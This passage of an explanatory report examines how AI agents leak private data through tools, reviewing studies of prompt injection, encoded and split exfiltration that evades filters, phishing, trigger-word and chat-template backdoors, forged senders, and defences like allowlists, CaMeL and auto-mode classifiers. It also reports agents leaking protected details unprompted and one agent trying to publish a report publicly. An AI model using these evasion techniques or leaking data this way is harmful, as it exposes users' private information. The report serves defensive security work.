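A language model first read the tools' descriptions and labelled what each tool could do. Three reviewers then checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage marked 5,666 tools, or 46%, as potentially risky. The researchers then tried to use those tools in Cursor and confirmed that 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of the total, had at least one of three abilities:

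| Confirmed ability | Typical tools | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in text that an outsider may have written | Web search, page fetching | 487 |
| Read private data | File reading, message history | 406 |
| Send or publish text outside | Email, web posting | 190 |

The numbers add up to more than 1,062 because 19 tools had more than one ability. Confirmed tools appeared on 370 of the servers.

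The figure of 190 is better read as a minimum, and the gap between 46% and 8.7% doesn't mean that the remaining tools are harmless. About 30% of the servers required access tokens that the researchers found hard to get, and others needed complicated software or didn't run reliably. They confirmed a sending tool on only 20 of the 54 communication and email servers, although sending messages is an obvious purpose for such a server.

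The categories also undercount exits. Zhao and colleagues use page fetching as an example of bringing text in, and they count only six tools in the survey as both bringing text in and sending it out. But a tool that can open any URL does both, so the survey probably contains many more than six.

Some of the labels also look doubtful. In one table, a server for Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site, has nine sending tools and none that bring text in, but the accompanying text describes it as having many that bring text in. If those nine tools were mislabeled and actually bring text in, the total for sending falls to 181.

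The researchers also tested whether an attacker could combine tools. They built ten chains, each with one tool from every category, and tried each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic execution on. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. In a separate test of one chain, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often leaked data, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

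The last tool in each chain helps show which tools belong in an exit register. Two chains ended with an email and one with a Slack message. The other seven ended with a tool that created or changed something, such as an issue, a shared document or a folder in a music collection. Searching tool names for "send" or "post" would have missed all seven.

The survey covers only some of the tools companies use. *Exposed by Design* cites an estimate from Censys, a company that scans the internet, of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints in May 2026. The paper's own scans confirmed about 640 active servers. Many companies also write private tools, as the shop did for its order database, and a public survey won't include them. Even when a survey classifies a tool correctly, the shop still has to find out who can read its tickets and where its help desk forwards notes.

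## How are exits tested, and what have the tests found?

The shop's exit register lists five paths by which private data could reach an outsider. The staff can test whether the agent leaks data along these paths by planting a canary, a unique fake secret, in test data. They give the agent an ordinary task that includes a hostile ticket, then look for the canary where the outsider would see it.

### Running a canary test

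The shop could test its agent in five steps:

1. Add a fake customer to a copy of the order database, with a street name that exists nowhere else.
2. File a ticket from a test account, with instructions to disclose that customer's address through one of the exits.
3. Ask the agent to handle the ticket as usual.
4. Look for the street name at the observer's end.
5. Repeat the test with other wordings, and with harmless tickets for comparison.

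| Exit | Where to look for the canary |
|---|---|
| Ticket reply | The ticket's page as the customer sees it, and the notification email |
| Email | The recipient's mailbox |
| Page request | The web server's log, and the log of the domain's name server |
| Webhook | The requests that reach a stand-in for the courier's server |
| Link preview | The linked server's log |

The shop should own every mailbox and server in the test, so that a successful attack sends data to nobody else. Using a different canary for each exit shows which exit leaked.

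An agent can send data out and then write a normal summary, so its answer may not reveal the leak. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores agents from a log of what the receiving server got and disregards what the agents report.

The canary should resemble the data the company wants to protect, because an agent that protects a fake card number may still give away a customer's travel dates. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 agents leaked credit-card details in 17.1% of cases on average, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%.

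Searching for the exact canary can also miss a leak, because the model may encode it, as in ShadowLeak. In *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o was asked to disguise a secret and reliably produced five of six encodings, including Base64 and the secret spelled backwards. The tester should search for encoded versions of the canary, and for pieces of it spread over several requests.

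Some leaks contain no recognisable copy of the leaked data. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that exact matching missed leaks that an attacker could still use. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers told eight commercial models to protect a secret number while answering unrelated questions, then recovered secrets from the answers. A string search could miss this kind of leak, and it would also miss information encoded in an agent's choice between two links.

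### Control runs and what a zero can show

To show that the hostile text caused the leak, a tester also needs runs without that text. If the canary still leaks after an ordinary ticket, the agent is exposing data even when no one is attacking it.

A second kind of control checks that the agent can still do its job, because an agent can have a low leak rate simply by doing very little. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 sent account details to a fake site in only 1.8% of runs, but it also submitted nothing in 88.3% of the matching runs with a genuine site.

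The tester should also check the tool log to see whether the agent read the canary. If the agent never opened the fake customer's record, the absence of a leak doesn't show whether the exits are secure. Huang and colleagues likewise distinguish internal exposure (the private items that a system selects for its work) from external leakage (the items that an outsider can recover).

Even a valid zero leaves some doubt. Rahman and Kim use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of rates that fits a result. For no leaks in *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is

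3.84 / (n + 3.84)

| Runs without a leak | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | 11.4% |
| 48 | 7.4% |
| 120 | 3.1% |
| 381 | 1.0% |

The row with 48 runs comes from a real test. Rahman and Kim put hostile pages on the web and asked the ChatGPT product to summarise them. It never repeated their canary, although some of the same attacks had succeeded every time against gpt-4o through OpenAI's API. They don't know what caused the difference, and they looked only at ChatGPT's replies. A company should test the product it uses, because a test of the underlying model may give a different result.

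The interval covers only random variation between repeats of the same test, and a small change of wording can affect the result far more. Ten types of plainly worded attack failed against gpt-4o in all 200 runs. Rahman and Kim then presented the secret as a routine part of the task, such as a signature that a form required. With one such page, gpt-4o sent the secret in all ten runs, but it did so in none of 20 runs when the page called the same field a credential.

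Five rewordings of the signature attack succeeded in 0% to 100% of runs, with an average of 52%. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tries three of them has about a 96% chance that at least one works. That estimate is based on five wordings of an attack they chose for its strength, and none of the 13 new pages they wrote around other excuses worked in 130 runs. Still, a tester who tries one wording and sees no leak has learned little about whether another wording would work.

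### Silent Egress

In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan and colleagues at eBay ran a canary test of web requests. Their agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and automatically read any page whose address the user mentioned. The user always asked for a summary of the page. Instructions in the page told the agent to send a secret to the researchers' server, which recorded every request.

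The researchers put the instructions in four places: the page's title, its description for search engines, its body text and the text of a link. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instructions were to send the secret whole or in four pieces. This gave 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations, and the researchers ran each 30 times.

They used two main measures:

P(egress) = runs in which at least one request reached the server / all runs

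Leak@k = runs in which at least one of the first k requests contained sensitive data / all runs

P(egress) counts any contact with the server, even if the request contained no secret. Leak@k counts a run even if only a fragment of the secret got out.

The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. It never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the hostile text evidently caused the requests. The agent's final answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so someone who checked only the answers would have missed about 400 of the 423.

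| How the agent sent the secret | Runs with a request | P(egress) | Leak@1 | Leak@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 238 of 240 | 0.992 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| In four pieces | 185 of 240 | 0.771 | 0.263 | 0.158 |

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. Lan and colleagues suggest this was because the longer instructions competed with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and because the model had to keep track of the pieces over several requests.

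They then tested defences, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried | Runs in which a request arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions from web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Marking the page's text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection", which blocks suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
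| Blocking addresses that contain words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Blocking random-looking values in addresses | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that network controls work much better than instructions to the model. The allowlist result supports this, because the agent tried to reach the attacker's server every time and the software blocked every request. But the researchers had left the attacker's domain off the list, so the result follows directly from the rule. It doesn't show how an allowlist would handle a permitted site that passes data on.

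### Errors and gaps in the paper

The results for split secrets contradict the paper's definition. A run whose first request contains sensitive data also has it among its first three requests, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. But the reported rates correspond to about 63 runs for Leak@1 and 38 for Leak@3, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Leak@1 is also surprisingly low. A run should count as a leak if its first request carried the first piece of the secret, but only about 63 of the 185 runs with a request counted as one. The detector may have missed short pieces, in which case the 73% fall in Leak@1 that the paper reports would be partly due to those misses.

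The paper also doesn't show how often an attacker could have reassembled the secret. It defines a "completion rate" for runs in which all four pieces arrive but doesn't report that rate. In its example, the agent splits a 20-character key into four pieces of four characters, which leaves out the last four digits.

Two of the filters may have succeeded because they matched words in the test. "Redirect detection" blocked any address with "collect" in its path, and the paper's example requests go to `/collect`. The word filter blocked "secret" and "api_key", and the example key begins with `SECRET_API_KEY`. An attacker could easily rename the path, and most real secrets don't contain the word "secret".

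The last filter blocked values with high entropy, a measure of how varied their characters are, when the agent made a request. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the filter was on. This is surprising because such a filter can block a request but can't stop a model from attempting one, unless someone tells the model about the filter.

The filter shouldn't have blocked the example key, because the key's entropy is about 3.85 bits per character, below the threshold of 4.0. If the test used this key unencoded, something else must explain why nothing arrived, such as a fault in the software or in how it counted attempts.

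The word filter's result has a similar problem. The filter caught few attempts, and the paper suggests that the model sometimes encoded the key, which would have let it pass the filter. But an encoded key would then have reached the server, and none did.

The researchers tested the defences in only one of the 16 configurations, which had instructions in the body text, direct delivery and an unsplit secret. They therefore never tested "redirect detection" on a redirect. The paper also claims that splitting a secret gets it past simple content filters, but the researchers did not test their filters on a split secret.

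Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their 88% figure comes from a setup that favoured the attacker. They placed the secret directly in the model's input, whereas the shop's agent would first have to search the order database. Rahman and Kim tested the same small model with an explicit rule against sending the secret elsewhere. It leaked the secret in 10% of runs with plainly worded attacks and 62.5% with reworded ones. Lan and colleagues' paper is more useful for showing where to look for leaks than for estimating how often agents leak.

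### Fake login pages and current models

Qwen2.5:7b and gpt-4o are now old. Ahmed and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, using phishing instead of injected commands. They gave each agent invented account details and led it to a fake login page. In one setting, the user asked the agent to log in at a given address. In the other, the user only asked it to sort an inbox that contained a phishing email.

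| Model | Leaks when told to log in | Leaks when sorting an inbox | Genuine inbox requests with no form submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

Ahmed and colleagues count the runs in the last column as failures, but an agent that tells its user about a bill instead of logging in without being asked may be doing what the user wants.

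Who could read the leaked data also varied. The most successful trick used the service's real hostname over an unencrypted connection. It worked on the seven models in 81% to 94% of runs when they were told to log in. Outside the test, the password would go to the right company, but someone watching the network could read it. Excluding these cases, Sonnet 5's leak rate when told to log in would be about 10% instead of 19.9%.

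Most models did better when given each service's official domain and told to compare it with the page's address. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the model completed more genuine logins. The comparison couldn't reveal that a page on the correct domain was unencrypted.

All these leaks went through web forms. The agents could also reply to emails in the inbox setting, but the benchmark gives no separate leak rate for replies.

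### Leaks through workplace apps without an attacker

Guo and colleagues tested email, chat, shared documents and calendars with no attacker. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to email a manager about the candidates for a job. The agent added a note from a background check about one candidate's criminal record, which the manager had no right to see.

The benchmark has 936 such tasks. The leak rate in a single run depended on both the model and the software around it:

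| Model and software | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

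These rates greatly overstate how often agents leak data in ordinary office work. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to tempt agents into including too much, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which another agent had already leaked data. A language model judged the results, and a person who checked 50 tasks agreed with it on 46. People can disagree about what counts as a leak, for example over whether a hotel should learn a guest's preferences.

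Comparing destinations is more useful, although the results still depend on the choice of tasks. When an agent could write to WhatsApp, protected details it had read were most likely to leak there. Google Docs and calendars were also common destinations. Leak rates were especially high in Atlassian's tools for most models, but not for Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. A company that tests only email would miss these differences.

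Repeating the tasks found more leaks. Over five runs, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46% of tasks. If every task had the same 32.5% chance of leaking in each run, that figure would have been 86%, so the leaks evidently concentrated in certain tasks. After a few repeats, the shop's staff would probably learn more from a new task or wording than from another repeat.

### Altered models and chat templates

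A canary test with hostile tickets can miss a threat built into the model. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained open-weight models to leak whenever certain ordinary words appeared together, such as "gradient" and "homework". The agent then looked up stored information about the user, encoded it, and sent it out in what looked like a search request. Matsuoka reports that the trigger worked more than 94% of the time, and considers the experiment strong evidence that the attack is possible but not that it is common. Zhang and Pei used invented profiles and stole no real data.

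An attacker can also leave the model's weights unchanged and alter its chat template, a small program that puts each conversation into the format the model expects. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines that inserted hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appeared. In tests across 18 models, the altered templates made models include an attacker's web address in more than 80% of answers when the trigger phrase was present. Automated security scans on Hugging Face didn't detect the altered files.

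The shop's canary test would find either alteration only if a test ticket happened to contain the trigger. A company that downloads open-weight models can compare the chat template with the original developer's copy. Altered weights are harder to spot, but Zhang and Pei's attack still needs an exit through which the agent can send requests to the attacker's server.

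## Which exits can be closed, and at what cost?

Closing an exit stops data from leaving through it, whether the model has been altered or misled by a hostile ticket. The shop can close exits with rules in ordinary code, which apply whatever the model writes. It can also have a person or another model check for dangerous actions, which usually preserves more of the agent's functions, but the checker will sometimes miss one.

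### Restrictions in code

Each of these restrictions closes one exit, leaves another open and takes something away from the agent:

| Restriction | Exit it closes | Exit it leaves | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove `fetch_page` | Page requests | Link previews in the staff chat | Check a courier's website |
| Allow only tools that read | Replies, emails, notes and chat messages | Page requests | Answer customers |
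| Take email recipients from the account record | Email to a stranger | Another customer's data in an email to the right person | Write to a supplier or a new address |
| Save every comment as an internal note | Public replies | The webhook that copies notes to the courier | Answer a customer without an employee's help |
| Switch off previews and remote images | Requests that staff programs make when they display a message | Links that someone clicks | Show previews and pictures |
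| Check the account as well as the domain | Uploads to a stranger's account on a permitted service | Public pages and counters on that service | Use a partner's account |

Some of these restrictions only move the data to another exit. For example, an internal note on a "damaged" ticket still reaches the customer through the courier, so the shop has to change the webhook before it can rely on internal notes.

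A tool with a fixed recipient might look like this:

```python
def email_customer(subject, body, task):
    ticket = helpdesk.get_ticket(task.ticket_id)
    customer = accounts.get(ticket.customer_id)
    mail.send(to=customer.email, cc=[], bcc=[],
              reply_to="support@shop.example",
              subject=subject, body=body)
```

The model fills in only `subject` and `body`. The program that starts the task supplies `task`, so a hostile ticket can't change the address, add a blind copy or redirect the answer. The shop can write a similar tool for each supplier, though an employee would have to handle any supplier without one.

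The same method can enforce David C's rule on what the agent reads. If `search_orders` takes the customer's number from the ticket and returns only that customer's orders, the agent can't leak anyone else's address through any exit. But it also can't detect that ten customers have reported the same kettle fault. The customer's record may also include fields the customer shouldn't see, such as a fraud flag, so the search should leave those out.

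Checking the account behind a request takes more work. After researchers made Cowork upload files to an outsider's Anthropic account, Anthropic began to treat each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because an attacker may be able to use every function that a permitted domain offers (*How we contain Claude across products*, May 2026). Anthropic put the account check inside Cowork's virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers'. A company would need a separate check for each service it permits, and some services won't provide a way to build one.

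Isolation has other drawbacks. Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default. Anthropic says it reduced permission prompts by 84%, but acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that each new capability needs configuring. Cowork's virtual machine also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

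### Lockdown Mode and the default settings

Lockdown Mode applies several such restrictions to ChatGPT at once. OpenAI announced it for enterprise, education and healthcare plans on 13 February 2026 and began rolling it out to personal and small business accounts on 4 June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

In OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The user may get stale search results or none. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers, and it can't download files for analysis or let code written in its Canvas editor use the network. Deep Research and agent mode are off. Users can still upload files and generate images, according to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

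The mode doesn't change network access in Codex. It also doesn't automatically switch off connected apps in company-managed workspaces, so an agent there may still be able to send email or edit a ticket. Administrators have to choose which actions to allow, and OpenAI ranks the risk by who can see the result. It advises against write actions, even in a trusted app, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see their side effects. An administrator can't confirm that for a support agent's public replies, because the author of a hostile ticket can read them.

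Willison infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users from a determined data thief. OpenAI's announcement gives this some support. OpenAI says the mode entirely disables some features that are normally on because it can't give strong guarantees about them.

The default settings still include protections, such as the check on URLs, and OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users. Someone who rarely connects private data to ChatGPT may reasonably agree. A company whose agent reads strangers' messages all day has less reason to agree, because anyone can try to attack the agent as often as they like.

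OpenAI also now puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features that use the network. The label helps a person decide whether to turn a feature on, but it doesn't restrict the feature afterwards.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, is a guide to which abilities an agent may combine. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

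- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

A person or some other reliable check has to supervise any agent that needs all three in the same session.

The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the last property also covers changes that send no data out, such as deleting an order. The shop's agent has all three properties when it reads a ticket, looks up an order and writes a reply. Under Meta's rule, the shop must either supervise the agent or divide its work between sessions. One session could read the ticket and pass on only an order number, which ordinary code would check against the customer's account. Another could look up the order and write the reply without reading the ticket. That works for "Where is my parcel?" but not for a complaint whose details the reply must address.

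Splitting a task into sessions helps only if hostile text doesn't pass between them. A note or stored memory that one session writes and the next reads can carry the attacker's instructions. The rule also depends on classifying tools correctly. A developer who classifies `fetch_page` as read-only could think an agent has only two of the properties when it has all three.

### Separating the model that reads from the tools

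CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", divides the work between two models instead of between sessions. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send Zoë Hart the delivery date from the courier's latest email:

1. A privileged model sees the employee's request but not the email. It plans the steps: find the email, extract the date and send it to Zoë.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the date. It can't call any tools.
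3. Ordinary software stores the date in a variable and carries out the plan.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks where each value came from and who may receive it.

An instruction in the courier's email can't add a step, because the quarantined model that reads the email doesn't write the plan. The instruction could still make that model return something other than a date, which the check in step 4 is meant to catch. Supabase recommends this design to companies that run the whole system themselves, including the model.

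The check relies on information-flow labels. One kind of label lists the people who may read a value. When software combines two values *a* and *b*, only someone entitled to both may read the result:

readers(*a* with *b*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

Here ∩ means "the people on both lists". Zoë and the staff may read Zoë's order. Another customer, Omar, and the staff may read Omar's address. Only the staff are on both lists, so the software refuses to send Zoë an email that contains both the order and the address. If the model encodes Omar's address, the software still blocks the email, because the label depends on where the text came from and not on what it looks like.

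A stricter version also tracks choices that depend on private data, such as the choice between two links that tells a customer about a fraud flag:

```
if order.fraud_flag:
    open(link_1)
else:
    open(link_2)
```

A check on the links alone would let both through. Strict tracking gives the request the fraud flag's label because the flag determined which link the agent opened. A rule about known addresses doesn't stop an agent from leaking data through its choice of links, but strict tracking could.

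Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL's protection. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested CaMeL on 96 simulated tasks involving email, files, banking, travel and chat. An agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 83 tasks (86.5%) without CaMeL and 35 (36.5%) with its strict version.

Much of the loss occurs because labels tend to spread. If an agent summarises a hundred emails and one is confidential, the whole summary becomes confidential unless the software can track which email each sentence came from. Choi and colleagues found this hardest with long, unstructured text such as web pages. They also extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer, so their figure comes from a particularly cautious setup with one model. The shop's loss might be smaller, since most of its tickets need one of a few fixed plans, but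 somebody would have to write and maintain the policies.

### Asking a person

A company that wants to keep more of its agent's functions can have an employee approve risky actions. The employee can allow an unusual but legitimate email that a fixed rule would block.

Claude Code's users accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic's study of paid testers is better evidence, because only 143 of the 1,053 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command planted in their session.

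Testers also got worse with practice, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic says they worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a stolen order number in a long URL is much harder to notice.

Users seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them less often. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot attacks, because they may reject a plan when they just want the work done differently. The shop could therefore let its fixed-recipient tool send routine emails without approval and ask an employee only about messages to new addresses.

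### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these approvals with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Auto mode also scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if it finds a likely injection. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Some of auto mode's rules concern who can read the result. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. No attacker was involved, and an allowlist that included the public site would not have stopped the upload.

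In the tester study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands but still let 116 through. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused. For commands like these, it is clearly more reliable than a tired person.

The prompt injection results look stronger. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs that ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automatic reviewer.

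Most of Claude's resistance came from the models, not from auto mode. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch in this test. A separate pilot by Apollo Research inserted attacks directly into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that these attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses, so neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary use.

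The absence of successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence about new attacks than it appears, because the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, the Wilson formula would give an upper limit of about 0.5% on the success rate. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the limit is about 5%, and even that assumes they are a random sample of what attackers might try.

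The test's attacks were also optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but attackers can adapt to the model they face. Anthropic reports that on another benchmark, single attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

### What outsiders found

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it missed 11% of dangerous commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of the injection results. Anthropic sells the product and published the results itself, which doesn't make them wrong, but nobody appears to have independently repeated either the tester study or the injection test.

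On 26 August 2026, Johann Rehberger published an attack in which Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, downloaded files and ran an attacker's code without recognizing it. Willison (2026) recounts that in a few runs Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed instructions from the website. The surrounding files had changed what an ordinary command did.

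Rehberger reported success rates of 60% to 80% for the attack. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that these rates come from five runs of each version. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%. These results therefore show that auto mode can fail against an attack outside the commissioned test, but not how often it does. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger regards isolation and control of outgoing traffic as the real security boundary. Anthropic had not publicly responded when the article was published.

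*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions, compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported for ordinary use. The paper attributes the gap to its different and deliberately ambiguous workload.

Part of the cause was that the classifier never checked 36.8% of the agent's changes, because auto mode allowed edits to project files without a check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The tasks contained no injected text, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the test of 720 attempts. They do show that a check on commands can miss an agent that gets the same result by editing a file. If a company automatically publishes a project folder, such an edit can also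 send data to outsiders.

A classifier that compares actions with the user's request is also weak when the user pastes in the attacker's text. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to encode the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and network traffic would work, since the user had asked for the upload.

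These doubts haven't slowed adoption. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Agents that companies build with Anthropic's Agent SDK still start with manual approval, so each company has to decide whether to change that. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

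### Filters for hostile text and private data

A content filter can scan incoming text for hostile instructions or outgoing text for private data. Filters are attractive because the agent keeps all its tools.

Incoming attacks increasingly resemble ordinary business messages. OpenAI compares detecting them to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely available filter, detected 326 of 935 injected instructions (34.9%).

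A filter on outgoing data knows what it is looking for, but the model can change how the data looks. Suppose the filter searches for Zoë's order number, 48213:

| What the agent sends | Does the filter find the number? |
|---|---|
| `48213` | Yes |
| `NDgyMTM=` (Base64) | No |
| `31284` (backwards) | No |
| `482` in one request and `13` in the next | No |

The filter could decode Base64 and reverse numbers before searching. But the attacker can describe a new encoding in the hostile ticket, and the filter's developer would have to anticipate it. To catch split data, the filter would need to store earlier requests and try joining them. It can't block the individual pieces, because a piece like `13` appears in many harmless addresses. Blocking anything that looks random would also stop many legitimate links, which often contain long codes.

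Outgoing filters are still useful for catching accidental leaks, because an agent that copies a candidate's background check into an email usually doesn't disguise it.

### Forged senders and authors

Many rules depend on who wrote a piece of text. For example, the shop might tell its agent to share order details only when a colleague asks. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described agent data injection, an attack on such rules that gives the agent no new instructions.

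When an agent reads email, a tool gives the model a list of records, each with fields such as the sender and the body. Punctuation separates the fields and records. The mail system supplies the sender, but a stranger can write anything in the body, including text that imitates this punctuation and appears to start another email from a colleague. An ordinary program would still parse this as one email from a stranger, but the model may read it as two and follow the instructions in the fake one.

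The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because the model interprets punctuation by likelihood, not by fixed rules. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the attack produced false answers in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests on structured records such as emails, and succeeded in 33.3% to 100% of tests on web page data.

Defences against injected instructions did much less against forged data. Choi and colleagues tested 108 forgeries on the simulated office tasks, again with GPT-5.2:

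| Defence | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| Filter on incoming text | 50.0% |
| Second model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed in advance | 40.7% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL's two models without labels | 25.0% |
| Rules restricting each tool's parameters | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict labels | 0% |

Injected instructions succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts with no added defence. The comparison model flagged 14 of the 108 forgeries for human review, but gave the right reason for just one. It fails because the agent is still doing the task its user gave it, only with false information. A fixed plan fails for a similar reason. *SPA* (2026), which proposes another design based on information-flow labels, notes that an agent can follow its plan exactly and still send a message to a destination an attacker chose.

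Many of the forgeries changed an answer or an action without sending out private data, so these percentages are not leak rates. They also make labels alone look more practical than they are, because the agent completed only 35 of its 96 tasks under strict labels. Random tags interfere much less with the agent's work. The software adds an unpredictable code to each field's name so that the attacker can't imitate it. The agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, but forged entries got through when it had to add up or summarise a whole list.

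A person's approval may not help either. The researchers also forged the author of a GitHub comment, so that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took a stranger's command for a maintainer's. All three asked for approval before running it, but they named the false author in their explanations, which made the command look legitimate. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack works, and the researchers had not heard of any fix. The researchers demonstrated the attacks, and there was no public report of their use in a real theft.

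The forged sender exists only in the model's reading of the text. The mail system still has the correct one, so software that takes the sender from there is unaffected. The shop's `email_customer` tool would therefore still send to the address on the account, even if the model treated the message as a manager's request for a copy. An approval screen should likewise show the sender and recipient from the mail system instead of the agent's description of them.
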